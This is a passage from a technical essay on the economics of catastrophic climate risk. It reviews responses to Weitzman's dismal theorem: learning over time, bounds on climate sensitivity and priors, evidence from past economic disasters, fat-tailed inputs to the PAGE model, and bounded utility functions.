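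But if Roe and Baker's model is right, g probably stays at 2 whatever the government does. The tail in their model comes from uncertainty about feedbacks, processes by which warming causes further warming. These operate unless the human influence on the climate falls to exactly zero, which Millner considers virtually impossible within a reasonable time. He then tries cutting off the temperature distribution at some maximum, finding the best budget, and raising the maximum step by step. If the best budget converges, it converges to 100% of present consumption. Nobody would starve the living to reduce a risk to their descendants, so the model has to change, and Millner suggests changing the utility function.

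Adding a policy to the model therefore doesn't remove the problem, but makes it depend on how much abatement thins the tail. Millner concedes that existing research provides little evidence on this. His tail is also milder than Weitzman's because it is a power law in the level of consumption rather than in its logarithm, which is why η and γ matter.

A government might be able to set an emissions target without settling this question. Conte and Kelly point out that in a 2017 version of DICE, eliminating carbon emissions costs only 7.4% of world output. The target would therefore be zero whether a government should spend 10% of output or everything it has. The amount it should spend would still matter for further measures, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air or developing ways to reflect sunlight.

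### Waiting and correcting course

In all these models the government chooses once. Real governments can watch temperatures and change their policies, and Nordhaus thinks this greatly weakens the case for drastic action now. In Conte and Kelly's summary, he argues that if climate sensitivity is extremely high, temperatures will rise rapidly within the next 50 years, and governments can correct course when they see it. The argument assumes that the dangerous feedbacks act quickly enough to be visible by then.

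Weitzman agrees that waiting would be sensible for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which leave the air soon after people stop emitting them. But he estimates that about 70% of the carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains after 10 years, 35% after 100 years, 20% after 1,000 years and 10% after 10,000 years. The oceans also take up heat slowly, so a warning may come long after the emissions that caused the danger.

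In 2009, he knew of no viable technology for removing carbon dioxide quickly on a large scale, and he doubted that governments could shut down all emissions in a short time. Reflecting sunlight might cool the planet faster, but he thought it had fat-tailed risks of its own. He said that relying on a timely correction was closer to "an article of faith" than a scientific argument. Still, he conceded that research on learning could in principle decide the debate, and that no cost-benefit analysis had yet treated learning formally.

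Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, modelled a planner who doesn't know the strength of a climate feedback and learns about it from yearly temperatures, though random weather partly obscures its effect. The planner's uncertainty about the feedback follows a bell curve, but because the feedback multiplies warming, climate sensitivity has a fat tail. The planner's average estimate of sensitivity starts at 2.76°C, and Kelly and Tan count anything above 4.26°C as the tail.

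They found that the planner learns the exact climate sensitivity slowly but soon assigns much less probability to the tail. Estimating climate sensitivity to within 5% takes between 50 and 100 years. If the true value is moderate, the planner can reject the tail with 99% confidence in less than a decade. Averaged over all the values the planner initially considers possible, reducing the tail's probability to 0.1% takes about 17 years. In this model, a run of ordinary years is evidence against the tail, because a very sensitive climate would probably have warmed faster. Weitzman had instead emphasised that catastrophes are too rare for us to learn much about the tail from them.

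A planner who can't learn the climate sensitivity should initially emit 38% less than one who already knows it, while a planner who can learn it over time should emit 19% less. So about half of the extra cuts are worth making immediately, even with the chance to correct course later. If climate sensitivity turns out to be 5°C, the learning planner's emissions take only 14 years to come within 1% of the level a fully informed planner would choose. They then stay slightly below that level until year 53, to make up for having emitted too much at the start.

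In other models, the planner learns more slowly. Conte and Kelly describe one by Hwang and colleagues (2017) in which the uncertain feedbacks take longer to affect temperature. The planner needs more time to detect them but also has more time to respond, and can still make a correction. Holding warming to any given level costs more in a more sensitive climate, so the best temperature target is higher and a partial correction is enough.

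The size of the remaining precaution is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Jensen and Traeger show in *Structure, Shocks, and Speed* that seemingly similar ways of modelling learning can produce very different risk premiums in climate policy. Kelly and Tan also put an upper limit on warming, arguing that infinite temperatures are physically impossible. They acknowledge that without this limit the risk premium is infinite, however quickly the planner learns.

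## Can evidence or prior knowledge make the tail thin?

Kelly and Tan kept their answer finite by ruling out extreme warming in advance. Several critics of the dismal theorem think this is the right response in general. They think the fat tail comes from the prior, and that an analyst who knows some physics or history can exclude the values that make the expected loss infinite.

### Two ways to change the prior

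The analyst can put a hard upper bound on the spread s or choose a prior that falls fast enough as s grows. The earlier example of learning from data shows what each change does. She had ten observations at a typical distance of 0.5 from the mean, with η = 2 and k = 1, and the price of one sure future unit was infinite without a consumption floor.

If she puts an upper bound on s, every bell curve she still considers possible gives a finite price, so the average is finite too. The table shows how that average depends on the bound. The third column gives the probability she assigned to spreads above the bound before imposing it.

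| Largest spread allowed | Consumption left after a shock of one standard deviation | Probability of a larger spread | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1 in 110 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 14% | 1 in 52,000 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 5% | 1 in 2.6 million | 13 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1 in 44 million | 340,000 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1 in 400 million | 1.5 trillion |

An analyst who can defend a bound of 2 doesn't need to get it exactly right, because any bound between 1 and 2 gives a price of about two units. But if she can only place the bound between 3 and 5, she has learned almost nothing about the price, even though her data make spreads that large millions of times less likely than not.

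A prior that falls faster than any power can have the same effect. Suppose she multiplies her original prior by exp(−cs²). The price is then 1.78 at c = 2 but infinite at c = 1.99, and no conceivable evidence would let her choose between the two priors. This is an extreme case of the fragility that Geweke described. With any realistic consumption floor, however, the two priors give practically the same price, because the infinity at c = 1.99 comes from spreads above 23, where a shock of one standard deviation would leave less than a ten-billionth of today's consumption.

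Weitzman replies that any finite answer depends on the chosen bound or prior. He is right if the bound is loose, but if it is tight, its exact value hardly matters and conventional analysis works. The argument from prior knowledge therefore depends on whether anyone has good grounds for a tight bound.

### A bound on warming is not a bound on loss

In 2010 the economist Christopher Costello and colleagues proposed a hard bound on future warming. According to Dietz's *High impact, low probability?* (2011), they put this bound into a simple economic model and found that people would pay only a finite amount to avoid climate damage, even with η at 1 or above. Nordhaus cites their paper as a rigorous proof that a finite upper limit on climate sensitivity removes strong tail dominance.

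Dietz objects that Costello and colleagues allowed warming of up to 50°C but considered only mild damage functions, under which even that much warming did fairly modest harm. A society might collapse at a temperature far below the physical maximum. Weitzman had similarly argued in 2009 that even if physics limits how hot the planet can get, no physical law limits how much welfare people lose at a given temperature.

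Two damage functions that Weitzman compared in later work, both used by Roe and Bauman (2012) in *Climate sensitivity*, show how much this matters. In the milder one, which matches Nordhaus's DICE model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + 0.002388T²) of what it would have been without warming. The steeper one adds a term in T^6.754 to the denominator.

| Warming | Consumption left, milder function | Consumption left, steeper function |
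|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 99% | 99% |
| 6°C | 92% | 50% |
| 12°C | 74% | 1% |

A temperature bound gives a finite answer as long as some consumption remains at the bound, but the size of that answer depends mostly on the damage function. If warming can't exceed 12°C, the worst case is the loss of a quarter of consumption under the milder function and 99% under the steeper one. With η = 2, marginal utility in that worst case is 1.8 times its level without warming under the milder function and 10,000 times under the steeper one. Weitzman chose the steeper function for illustration. Evidence from moderate warming can't show which function is right, because the two are almost identical at 2°C, and nobody has data at 12°C.

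### How likely is very high climate sensitivity?

Weitzman based his estimate of climate sensitivity on 22 studies cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). From each study he took the value that sensitivity had a 5% chance of exceeding. These values had an average of 7°C and a median of 6.4°C. He concluded that there was about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and, judging from the shape of the tails, about a 1% chance of one above 10°C.

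He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost and other warming soils would release. The calculation uses a feedback gain g, which means that each degree of warming causes g degrees more, which cause g² more, and so on. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.2°C without feedbacks, so the total is

1.2 / (1 − g).

A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a gain of about 0.83. Margaret Torn and John Harte estimated from Antarctic ice cores that gases released by warming add about 0.067 to the gain. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C only to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to about 11.5°C and 10°C to about 22.6°C, because the denominator, one minus the gain, is already close to zero at these higher sensitivities. Weitzman rounded the two higher results down to 10°C and 20°C, and put the chances of exceeding them at 5% and 1%. He described these figures as "wildly uncertain,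 unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

Nordhaus objected to averaging percentiles. Suppose one study estimates an average from 10 observations and another estimates it from 10,000. If the observations have a standard deviation of 1, the upper 5% point for the error is about 0.52 for the small study and 0.016 for the large one. Averaging the two gives 0.27, but pooling all the observations gives 0.016, because the small study adds almost nothing to the large one. Nordhaus's own figures are a little higher, apparently because he used the upper 2.5% point. He also argued that Weitzman had no empirical basis for roughly doubling the temperatures to allow for carbon releases, and had ignored how long the releases would take.

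In his reply, Weitzman conceded that the best way to combine the studies was unclear. But he thought most climate scientists saw them as using different models and methods, not as repeated measurements within one correct model. In that case an analyst can reasonably average the whole distributions, and the average keeps their fat tails. He added that three published studies supported his adjustment for carbon releases, and that he would still worry if the chance of a sensitivity above 6.4°C were 2% instead of 5%.

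Who is right depends on how far the studies share the same errors. If their errors are independent, combining the studies should narrow the range considerably. The climate scientist James Annan, quoted by the website Skeptical Science, thought the upper limit lay close to 4°C and certainly well below 6°C. Roe and Bauman reply that such estimates depend critically on the prior and on how independent the lines of evidence are, neither of which scientists can easily establish objectively. The choice of prior therefore affects how people read the evidence that was supposed to settle it.

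Nordhaus also proposed an upper bound of his own. Ice from Vostok in Antarctica records temperature and carbon dioxide over the past 400,000 years, and the two rise and fall together. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so a line fitted to the data exaggerates the first effect. Let S be the true effect of carbon dioxide on temperature and b the effect of temperature on carbon dioxide. Let V and W be the variances of the other influences on temperature and on carbon dioxide. The expected slope of the fitted line is then

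S + bV(1 − Sb) / (W + b²V).

The added term is positive as long as the climate is stable, which requires Sb < 1. The fitted slope is therefore an upper bound on S. Nordhaus found a slope of 12.95°C, with a standard error of 0.40, and reduced it to 10.8°C because polar regions warm more than the planet as a whole. He suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

The bound cleverly uses a bias that normally makes such data useless, but it is less secure than its small standard error suggests. It comes from climates no more than a few degrees warmer than the present one, and feedbacks may be stronger in a hotter world. It also limits only the response to carbon dioxide already in the air, whereas Weitzman's 10°C was for the response to the gases people emit, including whatever the soils then release. In Weitzman's formula, a sensitivity of 12°C corresponds to a gain of 0.9, and adding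 0.067 to that gain raises total warming to about 36°C. A formula this sensitive is probably unreliable so close to g = 1, but the calculation shows that a bound on one response can leave the other almost unlimited.

Estimates have since narrowed. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Researchers still disagree about the middle of the range. In 2025 the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues argued for a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, while a report for the US Department of Energy emphasised studies with lower estimates than the IPCC's.

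A narrower range does not determine the tail beyond it. Suppose climate sensitivity has a median of 3°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, which is roughly one way to read the IPCC's figures. A bell curve for climate sensitivity and a bell curve for the feedback gain can both fit these two numbers. The chance of more than 10°C is about 1 in 230 million with the first curve and about 1 in 500 with the second.

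Even if an analyst gives the fatter curve a probability of only 1%, the chance of more than 10°C is about 1 in 50,000, and nearly all of that chance comes from the fatter curve. In *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, Weitzman (2012) generalizes this into the principle that the worse the damage under consideration, the more weight a decision maker should give to the fatter of the possible tails.

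### How soon could extreme warming arrive?

The full warming implied by a given climate sensitivity can take thousands of years to arrive, because the deep ocean absorbs an enormous amount of heat before the surface reaches its final temperature. Strong feedbacks make the wait longer because they slow the planet's loss of extra energy. In the simple model that Roe and Bauman describe, the adjustment time grows with the square of climate sensitivity. If a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5°C takes 50 years to complete about 63% of its warming, one with a sensitivity of 15°C takes 5,000 years.

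High climate sensitivity is still more dangerous, even though the full warming takes longer to arrive. Bauman, an economist, explained to a reader of his website that the first degree of warming comes sooner if sensitivity is high.

Roe and Bauman calculated how temperatures would rise after an immediate doubling of carbon dioxide. Even with feedbacks three standard deviations above their best estimate, warming takes about 250 years to reach 6°C. The energy the planet has absorbed by any finite date limits how warm it can be at that date. Temperature after two centuries, the horizon Weitzman uses, therefore has no fat tail, because of a physical limit rather than one the analyst imposed for convenience.

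They then calculated what people would pay to avoid the damage, assuming that η is 3 and that the economy would grow by 2% a year without warming. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, people would pay less than 1% of consumption, even with the steeper damage function. On the most extreme path, consumption after 250 years would be 66 times its present level, instead of 141 times without warming. People that rich would have a very low marginal utility of consumption, so present generations have little reason to make sacrifices for them.

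The result is very different when Roe and Bauman assume emissions keep growing through this century. Median warming in 2100 is then 4°C, with a range of about 3°C to 8°C. Willingness to pay is 0.3% of consumption with the milder damage function and about 40% with the steeper one. The 40% comes from combining warming of a few degrees with a damage function that makes such warming disastrous. It doesn't come from a fat tail in climate sensitivity, because the temperatures in that tail are still centuries away.

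Timing is therefore a good answer to the claim that 20°C of warming should dominate policy, but only a partial answer to the theorem, which is about the logarithm of consumption. A thin tail in temperature can still produce a fat tail in log consumption if the damage function is uncertain enough. Roe and Bauman also treat 2% growth as certain, but if there is a chance that the economy will shrink for other reasons, future people may not be rich enough to absorb the damage. They themselves say that uncertainty about damages and growth is larger than uncertainty about temperature.

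### What past economic disasters show

Nordhaus avoided the damage function by looking at how far economies have fallen in the past. He collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and measured the change over every ten-year period, which gave him 6,543 overlapping observations. In about 11% of them, output per person fell by at least 15%, and in 1.1% it fell by more than half. Most of the worst cases followed wars or turmoil in the oil market. The largest fall was in Liberia, where output per person dropped 89% between 1984 and 1994.

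To use these data, Nordhaus needed to know how thin the tail has to be. Suppose that, near zero, the probability density of consumption is proportional to C^k, where a higher k means a thinner tail. Marginal utility is C^(−η), so each level of consumption adds an amount proportional to

C^(k−η).

The integral of such a power down to zero is finite only if the exponent is above −1. Expected marginal utility is therefore finite only if η < k + 1. Utility contains one more power of C than marginal utility, so expected utility is finite if η < k + 2.

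Nordhaus estimated an exponent of 4.22 for all the disasters and 2.36 for those in which output fell by more than 70%. Taking 3 as a representative value of k, he concluded that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is higher than most estimates. But his exponents describe the cumulative distribution, the probability that consumption falls to a given level or lower. If that probability is proportional to C^m, the density is proportional to C^(m−1), so k is m − 1. The condition for finite expected marginal utility is then η < m, so an exponent of 3 gives a threshold of 3 instead of 4.

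The table applies the corrected conditions to each of Nordhaus's estimates. The second sample covers the worst falls over periods of 5 to 25 years, and the third comes from a separate study of 24 relatively developed countries.

| Disasters | Estimated m (standard error) | η at which expected marginal utility becomes infinite | η at which expected utility becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All falls above the 15% threshold | 4.22 (0.16) | 4.22 | 5.22 |
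| 30 largest falls, over 5 to 25 years | 2.31 (0.43) | 2.31 | 3.31 |
| 50 largest falls, developed countries | 3.87 (0.55) | 3.87 | 4.87 |
| Falls of more than 70% | 2.36 (0.75) | 2.36 | 3.36 |

At Weitzman's suggested η of 2, every entry is finite, but for the deepest disasters the margin for expected marginal utility is only 0.36, about half a standard error. Nordhaus notes that the true standard errors are larger than those he reports because his ten-year periods overlap. He also notes that the most extreme points in his graph all come from Liberia. The data do not show that the tail is fat enough for the theorem, but they can't confidently rule this out for the worst disasters.

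A more basic problem is that Nordhaus's method assumes the tail of log consumption is thin. It fits a power law to the level of consumption, which implies a thin tail in the logarithm, so it can only measure how thin that tail is. If the tail were fat, no single exponent would describe the data. The estimated m would keep falling towards zero as the disasters got deeper, and would eventually drop below any given η. The fall from 4.22 to 2.36 is in that direction, but a handful of ruined countries is far too little evidence to show that the decline would continue.

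It is also unclear how much we can learn about a global disaster from national ones. Nordhaus finds it hard to see how climate damage could match the economic stress of the Second World War, genocide or long civil wars, and that is a fair reason to take the record seriously. But Liberia could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them, while the world as a whole has no outside trading partners or donors. Nordhaus's data also include nothing close to the falls of more than 99% that produced the infinity in the earlier example with ten degrees of freedom.

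### Putting fat tails into a climate model

Dietz took the opposite approach and put fat-tailed inputs into an existing model, PAGE, which calculates warming and economic damage for many randomly chosen sets of assumptions. The Stern Review, an earlier British government study, had used PAGE with climate sensitivity capped at 4.5°C. Dietz replaced this with a fat-tailed distribution that peaks at 2.6°C and has a 1% chance of exceeding 14°C. He also let the exponent of the damage function vary without an upper limit, with a 1% chance of exceeding 3.8.

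He ran 1,000 simulated futures up to the year 2200. If emissions continued unchecked, global damage reached 100% of consumption in 5.9% of them, compared with none under the Stern Review's assumptions. If governments tried to stabilise greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, it did so in 1.3%. Damage in PAGE can exceed everything the economy would have produced for consumption because it includes the money value of lost health and nature. Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010) similarly found that plausible values of the uncertain parameters in DICE can lead to economic disaster.

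These frequencies are only as reliable as the distributions Dietz chose, and he calls one of his assumptions about the damage exponent arbitrary. Still, they show that catastrophe was missing from earlier studies largely because those studies used narrow input ranges.

To keep expected utility finite, Dietz capped the damage at a fixed share of consumption. With η = 1 and future utility discounted at only 0.1% a year, raising the cap from 75% to just under 100% increased the cost of climate change from 11.7% of present income to 19.5%. The discount rate mattered about as much. Raising it from 0.1% to 1.5%, with the cap at 99%, reduced the cost from 15.5% to 8.4%. Dietz concludes that the tail matters a great deal but does not make the dispute over discounting irrelevant, as Weitzman had suggested it might.

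Dietz also found that the cost levels off at about 20% as the cap approaches 100%. His inputs have fat tails, but the cost stays finite because of the way he averages, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. He expresses the loss in each simulated future as a percentage and then takes the mean, so one future out of 1,000 can add at most a tenth of a percentage point. If he averaged utilities first, as expected utility requires, the 59 futures in which damage reaches the cap would pull the average towards minus infinity.

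## Does a bounded utility function remove the problem?

The infinity in Dietz's model doesn't depend on a fat tail. With η at 1 or above, any chance of total ruin makes expected utility negative infinity. Nordhaus gives the example of a killer asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. With η above 1, society should pay whether the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000.

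Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely undesirable. The continuity axiom of expected utility theory also rules out infinitely bad outcomes. It requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble that gives A with a small enough chance of C is still better than B. If C is infinitely bad, no chance is small enough. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, conclude that economists must either exclude the distributions that produce infinities or put bounds on utility. Critics who want thinner tails exclude the distributions, while Arrow and Priebsch explore bounded utility.

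### A bound on utility does not bound marginal utility

If η is between 0 and 1, utility already has a lower bound. At η = 0.5, U = 2√C, which is 2 at today's consumption and 0 at zero consumption, so an asteroid can't reduce utility by more than 2 units. Suppose the $10 trillion is a tenth of what the world consumes. Giving it up lowers utility by 2 − 2√0.9, or about 0.103 units, so deflecting the asteroid is worthwhile only if the chance of impact is above about 5%.

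Marginal utility, however, is 1/√C, which still goes to infinity as consumption approaches zero. The dismal theorem is about marginal utility, so it holds at η = 0.5 as well as at η = 2. In the earlier example, where people two centuries from now have a 1% chance of having nothing, the government should send them about 4% of today's consumption with η = 0.5, instead of 13%.

The price of a sure unit is finite for every distribution only if marginal utility is itself bounded. That bound also limits how far utility can fall. If today's consumption is set to 1 and marginal utility never exceeds 100, a fall to zero consumption lowers utility by at most 100 units.

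Arrow and Priebsch prove that marginal utility is infinite at zero consumption whenever relative risk aversion is still positive there. The converse is false, as they show with a function that equals C(1 − ln C) at low consumption. Its marginal utility there is −ln C, which goes to infinity as consumption approaches zero, but so slowly that relative risk aversion falls to zero. In Weitzman's model −ln C equals −Y, and a Student-t distribution with more than one degree of freedom has a finite mean, so the expected marginal utility from the bad tail would be finite. The theorem therefore holds only if marginal utility rises fast enough as consumption falls, as well as being infinite at zero.

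### When a thin tail justifies more spending

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that marginal utility should become very large, but not infinite, as consumption approaches zero. He then shows that, with marginal utility capped, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

In Pindyck's model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), so 10°C destroys 91% of consumption, compared with 19% in Nordhaus's DICE model. Marginal utility is (1 + T)^η, with η set to 2. Pindyck assumes no discounting and no economic growth. He compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century. One is exponential, with a thin tail and an average of 2°C. The other is a Pareto distribution, a power law with an average of 3°C, in which the chance of exceeding T is (1 + T)^(−4/3). He chose them so that both give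 about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 37% | 23% |
| 3°C | 22% | 16% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.005% | 1.7% |

Without a cap, expected marginal utility is 13 for the exponential distribution and infinite for the Pareto. Pindyck then lets marginal utility rise with warming up to a certain temperature and holds it constant above that. The next table shows results from his formulas for several caps.

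| Temperature at which the cap applies | Consumption left | Highest marginal utility | Expected, exponential | Expected, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 36 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 9% | 121 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 6% | 256 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99°C | 1% | 10,000 | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 999°C | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 13.0 | 298 |

The thin-tailed exponential distribution gives a higher value than the fat-tailed Pareto for every cap up to nearly 10°C. Each degree of warming up to the cap contributes the rise in marginal utility over that degree, multiplied by the probability that warming gets that far. That probability is higher under the exponential up to about 4.6°C and higher under the Pareto beyond that. With a cap below nearly 10°C, the Pareto's larger contributions above 4.6°C don't make up for its smaller ones below, because warming beyond the cap counts as no worse than warming at the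 cap.

The reversal survives some changes to the assumptions. If marginal utility triples on reaching the cap, the exponential still ranks above the Pareto for caps up to 6°C. It also does so when η is 3, though over a somewhat smaller range of caps. If Pindyck raises the exponential's average to 3°C to match the Pareto's, it ranks higher for caps up to about 26°C, but raising the average also gives it a 22% chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

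Pindyck concludes that it is a mistake to ask only whether a tail is fat or thin. A government can justify insurance against catastrophe without a fat tail if the probability of catastrophe is significant and the benefit of preventing it is large enough. But the reversal needs a fairly low cap. In his main case, it occurs only if an extra dollar is never worth more than about 115 times what it is worth today. The limit is about 600 times with η at 3, and about 700 times if the two distributions have the same average. The temperatures in the last two rows of the table are absurd, but those rows show what happens if marginal utility keeps rising until people have 1% or 0.1% of today's consumption. The fat tail then matters a great deal, and the answer depends on the cap, as Weitzman said it would. Pindyck's fat tail, like Millner's, is milder than Weitzman's because it is a power law in the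 level of consumption.

A finite willingness to pay also lets a society compare several threats, which Pindyck thinks weakens the case for spending heavily on any one of them. Suppose there are twelve possible catastrophes, including nuclear terrorism and an uncontrollable virus, and society would pay 10% of output to avoid each if it were the only one. Society can't pay that much for all twelve, because the total would be 120% of output. The other threats also make the future poorer on average, which raises the value of preventing a climate catastrophe, but Pindyck expects the strain on the budget to outweigh this unless there are only a few threats.

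### Smooth alternatives to constant risk aversion

Pindyck's cap puts a kink in the utility function. Millner avoids this by using harmonic absolute risk aversion, a family of functions common in finance. Apart from a constant factor, marginal utility is

U′(C) = (ν + C/η)^(−η),

where ν (nu) is a positive number. Relative risk aversion is C/(ν + C/η). It is zero at zero consumption and approaches η as people get richer. With ν = 0 the function has constant relative risk aversion again, but for any ν above zero, marginal utility at zero consumption is finite.

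Millner sets η to 4 and gives log consumption a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which has very fat tails. As ν rises from 0.001 to 1, the price of a certain unit of future consumption falls by a factor of about 100 million. The price hardly changes once ν is above 1, so he suggests using values in that range when tails are fat.

In *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011) derive more general conditions for a utility function to avoid the problem. They prove that expected utility can rank every possible distribution only if utility is bounded. Their condition for the price of a sure unit assumes that absolute risk aversion (relative risk aversion divided by consumption) never rises with consumption and that relative risk aversion never falls. Under these assumptions, the price is finite for every distribution if and only if the integral of absolute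 risk aversion from zero to some positive consumption level C is finite.

Absolute risk aversion is the rate at which the logarithm of marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Its integral from zero to C is therefore ln U′(0) − ln U′(C), which is finite exactly when marginal utility at zero is finite. Constant relative risk aversion fails this test because absolute risk aversion is then η/C, whose integral down to zero is infinite. Ikefuji and colleagues attribute the dismal theorem to combining a utility function with an incompatible distribution. According to Millner, Arrow (2009) takes much the same view in *A note on uncertainty and discounting in models of economic growth*.

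Ikefuji and colleagues test two functions that pass. One is exponential utility, 1 − exp(−βC). They prefer the other, which they call Pareto utility. It belongs to Millner's family, and with their parameters it corresponds to η = 2.5 and ν = 0.1 when today's consumption is 1. Both functions have a relative risk aversion of about 2 at today's consumption.

They put these functions into a simplified version of DICE with two ten-year periods and a random shock to output. With constant relative risk aversion, replacing a normal shock with a Student-t shock with ten degrees of freedom makes expected welfare infinitely bad. With Pareto utility, the same change has almost no effect. At the highest level of uncertainty they consider, the best policy initially cuts emissions by 8.59% with the normal shock and 8.61% with the Student-t.

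Without uncertainty, the best cut is 9.24%, so uncertainty makes the planner cut emissions *less*. The planner instead invests more, about 156 units compared with 125, as savings against a bad future. This is because the shock multiplies output by a random factor whose distribution is the same at every temperature, so cutting emissions can't make the worst shocks less likely. The exercise shows that a bounded utility function can give stable answers with a fat tail, but we can learn little from it about a policy that would thin the tail.

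### Too much weight on catastrophe, or too little?

A lower bound on utility makes society willing to ignore the asteroid at some probability. The table shows that probability for several functions, assuming again that deflection costs a tenth of today's consumption. The payment is worthwhile if the chance of impact exceeds

[U(1) − U(0.9)] / [U(1) − U(0)],

the utility cost of giving up a tenth of consumption divided by the cost of losing all of it.

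| Utility function | Relative risk aversion today | Marginal utility at zero consumption, as a multiple of today's | Chance of impact above which society should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, η = 2 | 2 | infinite | any chance above zero |
| Harmonic, η = 4, ν = 0.001 | 4 | 4 billion | 1 in 43 million |
| Harmonic, η = 2.01, ν = 0.0025 | 2 | 42,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Pareto utility | 2 | 56 | 1.3% |
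| Exponential utility | 2 | 7.4 | 3.5% |
| Harmonic, η = 4, ν = 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.6% |

These calculations count only one period's consumption, and the thresholds would be lower for an impact that also ended all later consumption. Even so, the last row is hard to accept. Millner's price becomes stable at this value of ν because destitution is only moderately bad under this utility function. An extra unit of consumption is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone living normally, and a society with this function would accept a 5% chance of losing everything rather than give up a tenth of its consumption.

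Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, argue that expected utility theory can give catastrophes either too much weight or too little. With plausible risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate the evaluation of a project even when its probability is negligible, which they call the tyranny of catastrophic risk. With low risk aversion, the catastrophe stops mattering as its probability goes to zero, which they call negligence and also consider ethically unacceptable. In an earlier version (2010), they add that avoiding the tyranny requires implausibly low risk aversion. They also warn that most alternatives to expected utility aim to give catastrophes more attention, and so might make the tyranny worse.

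Their objection to negligence rules out too much if it applies at every probability. Any finite loss multiplied by a small enough probability is negligible, so someone who never accepts ignoring such a loss has to keep paying for protection against Nordhaus's asteroid. The objection is much stronger against ignoring a 5% chance of ruin than against ignoring a chance of 1 in 10^1,000,000. The boundary between chances society may ignore and those it may not is therefore what matters, and the table shows that utility functions with the same risk aversion today imply widely different boundaries.

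The concern about negligence predates the dismal theorem. In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) calculated that expected utility theory, as analysts then applied it, limits the share of utility a society can sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe, and that this limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) use asteroids to make the opposite point from Nordhaus, finding that the expected losses from asteroids and global warming appear not to justify any action to avoid extinction.

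Chichilnisky (2000), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*, states this insensitivity precisely. If utility is bounded and one policy is better than another, there is a probability below which no change to an event's outcomes can reverse the ranking. She considers this a defect and proposes new axioms. Millner uses the same theorem to defend bounded utility, arguing that any bound, however low, removes the dismal theorem as an obstacle to choosing a policy.

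With a fixed bound on utility, society can safely ignore sufficiently unlikely events, but how unlikely they must be depends on the bound. Suppose utility always lies between −B and 0, and one policy's expected utility is 0.01 higher than another's. Changing what happens in an event with probability p can alter each policy's expected utility by at most pB, so the ranking cannot change if 2pB is less than 0.01. With B = 100, an analyst can ignore any event less likely than 1 in 20,000. With B = 1 million, she can ignore only events less likely than 1 in 200 million, and few people would trust a climate model to estimate probabilities that small. A large enough B therefore brings back the practical problem, even though a best policy now exists in principle.

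### Which function is the right one?

Weitzman objects that bounds on utility, like thinner tails, are arbitrary. Millner answers that bounds seem arbitrary only to someone who takes constant relative risk aversion as the norm. The axioms of expected utility don't specify a utility function, and economists favour constant relative risk aversion largely because it is easy to work with.

Millner is right that the usual utility function has no special authority, but this doesn't tell us which one to use instead. In the table, the constant function with η = 2 and the harmonic one with η = 2.01 are practically indistinguishable in ordinary life. Even at half of today's consumption, their relative risk aversion is 2 and 1.99 respectively. Yet the constant function requires society to pay for deflection at any probability, while the harmonic one requires it only when the probability is above 1 in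 1,900. We can't choose between them by observing how people insure their houses or invest their savings.

Weitzman treats the form of the utility function as a further kind of structural uncertainty. Weitzman (2009), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, compares two ways for warming to reduce welfare. Most climate models use a multiplicative form,

U = −(1 + hT²)/C,

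where h is a small constant. Warming then acts like a percentage cut in consumption. In the additive form,

U = −1/C − hT²,

warming does harm that extra consumption can't reduce, such as the loss of things people value but can't replace with goods. At today's consumption, C = 1, the two are identical.

The multiplicative and additive forms diverge as people get richer. Weitzman chooses h so that 2°C of warming is as bad as losing 2% of today's consumption. He lets consumption grow by 2% a year for 150 years, to about 20 times its present level, and applies no discount for time. People today would then pay 0.4% of their consumption under the multiplicative form, and 7.5% under the additive one, to prevent 4°C of warming at the end of that period. Under the multiplicative form, the warming would have to reach 18°C before they would pay 7.5% to prevent it.

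Weitzman's additive example also shows that bounding the utility of consumption does not necessarily bound welfare. If the distribution of warming has a tail so fat that its variance is infinite, the average of hT² is infinite too, even if everyone is rich. An analyst would have to bound the harm from warming separately. The example doesn't show that the additive form is correct, and physical limits on how fast the planet can warm still apply.

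### The most risk-averse few

Millner himself finds a problem with moving from individuals to society. Even if every person's utility is bounded, total utility may not be. Suppose everyone consumes the same amount C and has the utility function

U = −(v + C)^(−φ),

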